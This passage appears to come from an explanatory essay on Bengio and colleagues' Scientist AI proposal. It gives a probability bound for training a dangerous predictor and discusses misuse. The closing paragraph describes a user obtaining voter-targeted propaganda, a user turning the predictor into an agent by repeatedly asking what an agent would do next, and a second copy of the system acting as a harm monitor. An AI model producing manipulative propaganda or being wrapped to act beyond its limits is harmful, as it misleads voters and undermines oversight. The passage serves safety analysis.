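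$$P(\text{dangerous predictor}) \leq C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

Suppose all the predictors possible before training are sorted into groups that fit the training objective about equally well. $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If no group has more than one dangerous predictor in a billion, and training multiplies that share by at most 1,000, the chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

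Bengio and colleagues offer arguments, not measurements, for expecting both numbers to be small. They count a predictor as dangerous only if it would cause harm that requires many coordinated errors or very large ones. A predictor chosen at random would hardly ever make errors that fit together in this way, and nothing in training directly favors one that does. The argument does not cover deliberate misuse of an honest predictor or the safety of agents built around one.

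A predictor without goals could still help someone manipulate people. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge in their 2025 paper that a user could ask Scientist AI for propaganda tailored to particular voters. A user could also turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do next and then doing it. To prevent this, they would have another copy of the system estimate how much harm each answer might do and withhold the most dangerous ones. That copy would need a good model of people, because it could not judge a piece of propaganda without predicting how voters would react. A STEM AI would be little use to a propagandist, but it also could not estimate the harm propaganda might do.
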